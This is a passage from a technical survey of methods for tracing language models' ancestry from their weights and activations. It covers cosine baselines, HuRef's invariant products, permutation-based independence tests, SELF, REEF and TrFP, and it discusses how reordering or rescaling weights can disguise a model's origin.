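| Alpaca | LLaMA, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.9998 |
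| Vicuna | LLaMA, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.9987 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaMA, extended to images | 0.9975 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | LLaMA, trained further on Chinese text | 0.9958 |
| LLaMA 2 | From scratch | 0.0151 |
| InternLM | From scratch | 0.0120 |
| OpenLLaMA | From scratch | 0.0116 |
| Baichuan | From scratch | 0.0095 |

Of the ten descendants, Chinese-Alpaca has the lowest cosine with LLaMA, but its weights are only about 5 degrees from LLaMA's. The four models that don't descend from LLaMA are all more than 89 degrees away.

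Even Baichuan's cosine is almost 800 standard deviations above zero under the random-direction baseline, so all four models would count as LLaMA's relatives. The cosines are more likely positive because the models' weights share a mean, as with the two untrained copies of ResNet50. The four unrelated models are a better baseline, and 0.015 is far below 0.996.

### Can training remove the resemblance?

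Zeng and colleagues then tried to remove the resemblance by repeating Alpaca's fine-tuning with a penalty on the absolute cosine between the model's weights and LLaMA's. Ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5 on eight benchmarks. With the penalty, the average was 40.3 when the cosine had fallen to 0.97, and about 33, close to random guessing, when it had fallen to 0.87. They concluded that a model can hardly move away from the direction of its base without losing its abilities.

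That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that one way of turning the weights quickly does damage, but long ordinary training can turn them much further without breaking the model. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured the cosine between Llama 2 7B and several of its descendants. It was 0.53 (58 degrees) for Code Llama, which had trained on 500 billion further tokens, and 0.51 (59 degrees) for Llemma, a mathematics model made from Code Llama. Both are working models.

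Even so, 0.51 is far above the average of 0.034 that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models. Pruning hides the relationship more. Versions of Llama 2 with whole units removed had cosines of only 0.02 to 0.03 with the original, presumably because the remaining weights no longer lined up.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin doesn't need to train it further, because reordering its hidden units changes the direction of its weight vector. Tang and colleagues reordered different parts of two models and compared each result with the original. The outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors.

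| Reordered part | Cosine, Qwen2.5 7B | Cosine, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dimensions inside attention heads | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Embedding dimensions | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Reordering only the feed-forward units leaves the attention weights and embeddings in place, so the reordered model keeps some of its cosine similarity to the original. Reordering the embedding dimensions affects nearly every matrix. After that, the cosine similarity between Llama 3.1 and its reordered copy is about as low as between Llama 3.1 and an unrelated model.

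### Products in which a reordering cancels

HuRef's answer is to compare products of matrices that stay the same under these changes. Let $E$ be a matrix with one row for each token's embedding, and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the query and key matrices of an attention head. An attacker can reorder the embedding dimensions with a permutation matrix $P$ and also insert an invertible matrix $M$ into the head, as described earlier:

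$$E'=EP,\qquad W_Q'=P^{\top}W_QM,\qquad W_K'=P^{\top}W_KM^{-\top}.$$

All three matrices have changed, but the product $EW_QW_K^{\top}E^{\top}$ has not:

$$E'W_Q'W_K'^{\top}E'^{\top}=E\,\underbrace{PP^{\top}}_{I}\,W_Q\,\underbrace{MM^{-1}}_{I}\,W_K^{\top}\,\underbrace{PP^{\top}}_{I}\,E^{\top}=EW_QW_K^{\top}E^{\top}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of this product is the attention score that token $i$ would give token $j$ if the head received their embeddings directly. The attacker has to preserve the model's real attention scores to keep its behaviour, so attention scores are a reasonable place to look for a fingerprint. HuRef also uses two similar products, one for the value and output matrices and one for the two feed-forward matrices.

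Models made from one base can have different vocabularies, so HuRef selects which tokens to use. It splits a large collection of text into tokens, drops any token that never appears, and keeps the 4,096 rarest of the rest, because further training changes the embeddings of rare tokens least. HuRef takes the three products from each of the last two layers, which gives six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, and computes the cosine between two models' tables.

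Publishing these tables would reveal some of a model's private details, such as the number of embedding dimensions. HuRef therefore converts the tables into a picture of a dog, and related models should get similar dogs. A developer can publish the picture with a cryptographic proof that it came from the stated model. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, 72 people judged the pictures correctly 94.7% of the time, although the image generator occasionally drew similar dogs for different models.

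HuRef's products resist reordering, but long training changes them more than it changes the weights. Tang and colleagues measured a version of Llama 2 trained on 13 billion tokens of Chinese. Its weights had a cosine of 0.93 with the original's, but the cosine for HuRef's products was only 0.46. The products' cosine was 0.018 for Code Llama and 0.016 for Llemma, so HuRef would classify both as unrelated to Llama 2.

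Multiplication explains much of this, because each product has four factors, counting the embeddings twice. If training leaves each factor with a cosine of 0.53 to its earlier value and the rest of the change is random, the product's cosine is about $0.53^4$, or 0.08.

### An exact test from random reorderings

Permutation symmetry makes the angle easy to disguise, but it can also provide the baseline that a comparison of weights needs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use it to test whether two models began from separate random weights. The basic version works as follows:

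1. Measure the distance between the weights of models A and B.
2. Reorder A's units at random, without changing its function, and measure the distance to B again. Do this 99 times.
3. Rank the original distance among all 100. If it is the shortest, the p-value (the probability of so extreme a result if the models are unrelated) is 0.01.

The p-value is exact because the original order of A's units is an accident. All the units in a layer draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so before training every order is equally likely. Suppose training also treats all units alike. Then reordering the starting weights $\theta_0$ and training from there gives the same result as training first and reordering afterwards:

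$$\mathrm{train}(\pi(\theta_0))=\pi(\mathrm{train}(\theta_0)).$$

The same training was therefore as likely to produce any reordered copy of A as A itself. If B is unrelated to A, the order of A's units has no connection to B, so the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. This is true no matter how uneven the weights are or what data the models were trained on. The test doesn't require an estimate of effective dimension or a collection of unrelated models.

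Only A has to meet the condition on training, so a developer can use the test on someone else's model without trusting them. Plain gradient descent and Adam both meet this condition because they apply the same rule to every unit. A method that based each unit's learning rate on its position would fail it, as would networks that give each unit a fixed role, such as those of Bürgin and colleagues.

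Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a borderline case. In any one training run, it affects some units differently from others, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the test remains valid if the random choice of units treats them all alike.

With 99 reorderings, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01. A faster version of the test instead pairs A's units with B's in each feed-forward layer by the cosine between their weights, then measures how closely the resulting order agrees with the original one. If the models are unrelated, the resulting order is random. A random order of only ten units would leave every unit in its place about once in 3.6 million times, and real layers have thousands of units. Because the units of each layer can be reordered separately, the results for different layers are independent, and Zhu and colleagues can combine them into one p-value.

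Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The distance test gave all 69 related pairs a p-value of 0.01, the lowest it could produce, and the matching test gave them p-values below $10^{-307}$, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. By their count, one of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

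The baseline helps to interpret Llemma's cosine of 0.51 with Llama 2, which might seem inconclusive on its own. Llemma's units are still closer to their old positions than chance can explain. The models' outputs were a poor guide to ancestry. Code Llama's next-word predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's did, even though Meta had trained the original LLaMA separately.

The matching test also linked Llama 2 70B to Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, again with a p-value at the limit. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but separate starting weights, had a p-value of 0.57.

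Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even when both models were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's answers. A developer who suspects someone of copying a model's outputs therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

### Models altered to hide their origin

Someone who steals a model can defeat the exact test by shuffling its units after fine-tuning, because their order is then as random as an unrelated model's. HuRef's products would still detect the theft, but Zhu and colleagues found a way to evade them too. HuRef leaves out the scale factors in the normalisation layers, so an attacker can alter the products by changing these factors and adjusting the next matrix to compensate.

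An attention head with one query dimension and one key dimension shows the problem. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1), the scale factors are (1, 1), and the query and key weights are also (1, 1). The query and the key both equal 2, so the token's attention score with itself is 4, and HuRef's product is also 4. If the scale factors change to (2, 0.5) and both sets of weights change to (0.5, 2), the query and the key each still equal 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the score is still 4. But HuRef's product omits the scale factors, so it becomes $(0.5+2)^2=6.25$.

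Zhu and colleagues combined this change with a rotation of the embeddings. The table compares Llama 2 7B with a disguised copy of itself and with other models.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Attention scores | Value and output | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (fine-tuned Llama 2) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA 7B (unrelated) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AmberChat (unrelated) | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
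| Disguised Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Disguised Vicuna 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The columns give the cosines of HuRef's three products. They are close to 1 for the undisguised descendant, but about as low for the disguised models as for the unrelated ones. The verifier can easily cancel this disguise by multiplying each set of scale factors into the matrix that follows it before computing the products. In the small example, the weights become (1, 1) again. This fix may not work against other attackers, who may find transformations that nobody has listed.

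Zhu and colleagues therefore built a test that doesn't depend on a complete list. It relies on the design of the feed-forward layers in Llama and many other language models, in which two matrices $G$ and $U$ read the same input $x$:

$$D\,\bigl(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\bigr).$$

Each hidden unit multiplies a signal from its row of $G$ by a signal from its row of $U$, and $D$ combines the results. An attacker who moves a row of $G$ must apparently move the same row of $U$, or the units will multiply the wrong signals. The test runs both models on the same text and matches their units twice, once by the signals from $G$ and once by those from $U$. If the models are related, both matches should recover the attacker's shuffle and so agree. If they are unrelated, the test still produces two matches, but there is no reason to expect them to agree.

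The test gave p-values at the limit of the computer's arithmetic for all 69 related pairs and for the disguised models. No theorem guarantees that the test's p-values are valid, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were again spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

The test could give a false alarm if separately trained networks learn matching units, as some of the image networks described earlier seem to, because both matches would then agree without any common origin. Zhu and colleagues checked this with two models that had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and a different order of examples. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They see no false alarm in these results, and four values are too few to prove much. But the values fall steadily, and language models usually train on far more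 than 18 billion tokens, so it would be worth repeating the check on a pair of fully trained models.

Another experiment suggests that the test detects more than inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer of Vicuna with a new layer, twice as wide, that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn. The test still linked every new layer to Llama 2, with values of $10^{-26}$ or less. This makes the test hard to evade, but the test can also link a layer to another model when the layer contains none of that model's weights.

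The test can also trace parts of a model. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test found a source for each of the smaller model's 28 layers among the larger model's 32. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth layer starting with the 11th. In the first layer, the units Meta kept were spread across the original layer rather than taken from one block.

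### Matching and singular values

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later method from HuRef's developers, aligns two models' weight matrices by solving an assignment problem and compares them with a corrected version of CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. It takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card and classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly, including models changed by pruning or long further training. The false alarm rate is probably low, but 90 unrelated pairs without an error can't rule out a rate as high as about 3%, which would matter in an accusation of theft.

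SELF avoids matching altogether. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, multiply a head's query and key matrices in two different ways. With the same disguise as before, the first product becomes

$$W_Q'W_K'^{\top}=P^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}P.$$

This only reorders the rows and columns of the original product, so its singular values stay the same. The second product becomes

$$W_Q'^{\top}W_K'=M^{\top}\bigl(W_Q^{\top}W_K\bigr)M^{-\top},$$

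which has the same eigenvalues as before. The fingerprint consists of the largest singular values and eigenvalues from several layers. Small changes to the weights have a limited effect on it, because no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the change.

SELF also removes a risk of false accusations. HuRef's products depend on a choice of tokens, and Zhang and colleagues show that a dishonest accuser could choose tokens that make two unrelated models look alike. SELF uses only the weights, so an accuser has no tokens to choose. But its proofs don't cover the trick with the scale factors, so a verifier should multiply those factors into the matrices here too.

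A more basic concern is that unrelated models may have similar singular values, as Ito and colleagues' image networks did. Discarding the singular vectors makes SELF immune to reordering but may also discard much of the evidence about ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gives this concern some support. It tested seven methods on small language models of known ancestry, with about 30 million weights each, and measured the probability that a method rates a related pair as more similar than an unrelated one. This probability was 0.73 for the distance between singular values and 1 for the plain cosine between weights. However, the plain cosine works best on undisguised models like these, and the test used feed-forward matrices instead of SELF's products.

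Another fingerprint uses only the standard deviations of a model's attention matrices. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), these form a pattern across the model's layers that stays stable during further training. If a matrix has a mean close to zero, its standard deviation is about its length divided by the square root of its number of entries, so this method compares magnitudes and ignores direction. Reordering the model's units doesn't change the standard deviations.

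But these lengths also depend on the training settings, as Wen and colleagues' two AdamW runs showed. Two developers who use similar settings might therefore get similar patterns without sharing any weights. An attacker can also change the pattern by doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix.

### Similar activations in unrelated models

Comparing the signals inside two models avoids the problem of reordering and works for models of different sizes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REEF*, run both models on the same texts and compare the resulting signals using CKA. For each model, CKA subtracts the average signal, then builds a table of the inner products between the signals for every pair of texts. The CKA score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026)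 points out. Reordering or rotating a model's signals doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the score.

With few texts and many dimensions, this cosine is close to 1 even for random signals. Suppose each model has $d$ random signal values of typical size 1 for each of $n$ texts. A text's inner product with itself is about $d$, while its inner product with another text is only about $\sqrt d$ and has a random sign. The diagonals of the two tables agree and the other entries don't, so

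$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

For 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions, this gives 0.976, the same score Tang and colleagues measured with random numbers. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonals lowered the score to 0.001.

The correction doesn't solve the problem for real models. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. The corrected scores averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training accounts for part of the similarity. Models trained on similar text seem to produce similar signals. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

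Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the signal. For each of 200 secret prompts, it records the length of the change relative to the length of the signal, the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's, and the total distance from the starting signal. All three depend only on lengths, which reordering doesn't affect. TrFP then subtracts the average over all prompts, leaving only the differences between prompts, and compares two models by cosine.

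The table shows how five methods classified pairs of models from seven families, where a score of at least 0.5 counts as a sign of common origin. AttnDiff compares how two models' attention responds to changes in a prompt.

| Method | Average score, related | Average score, unrelated | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
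| HuRef's products | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

A single threshold is unfair to some methods. AttnDiff's averages for related and unrelated pairs are far apart, so a threshold of 0.9 might have separated the two groups much better. The overlap in REEF's scores is a more serious problem, since no threshold can remove it. *Training Leaves Traces*, whose measure doesn't depend on a threshold, also found CKA weaker than the weight cosine. CKA scored 0.86 on its small language models.

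TrFP scored Code Llama and Llemma above 0.999 against Llama 2, even though the cosine similarity of their weights to Llama 2's had fallen to about 0.5. Its protection against deliberate evasion depends on keeping the prompts secret. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to lower their scores on one set of prompts, the scores on those prompts fell almost to −1, but the scores on the owner's secret prompts stayed above 0.5. A verifier who has to show the secret prompts in court can't safely use them again.

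### Parents, siblings and chains

Most of these scores are symmetric, so they can't show which of two related models came first. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish a model and its descendant from two descendants of a common ancestor. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes among models with independent origins, models from one series that share a design and training method, and models that share a pretrained base. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, for example, belong to one series, but Tang and colleagues counted them as unrelated because neither came from the other.

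Distances among three models can narrow down which descends from which. Suppose two teams fine-tune a base model $w$ by perpendicular updates $p$ and $q$ of length 1. Each result is at distance 1 from the base, and the two results are √2 apart, so the base is in the middle. But if one team makes $w+p$ and another fine-tunes that model into $w+p+q$, the distances are again 1, 1 and √2, with $w+p$ in the middle. A verifier can't tell from the three weight vectors alone whether the middle model is the parent of the other two or a link in a chain, and would also need release dates or other records.
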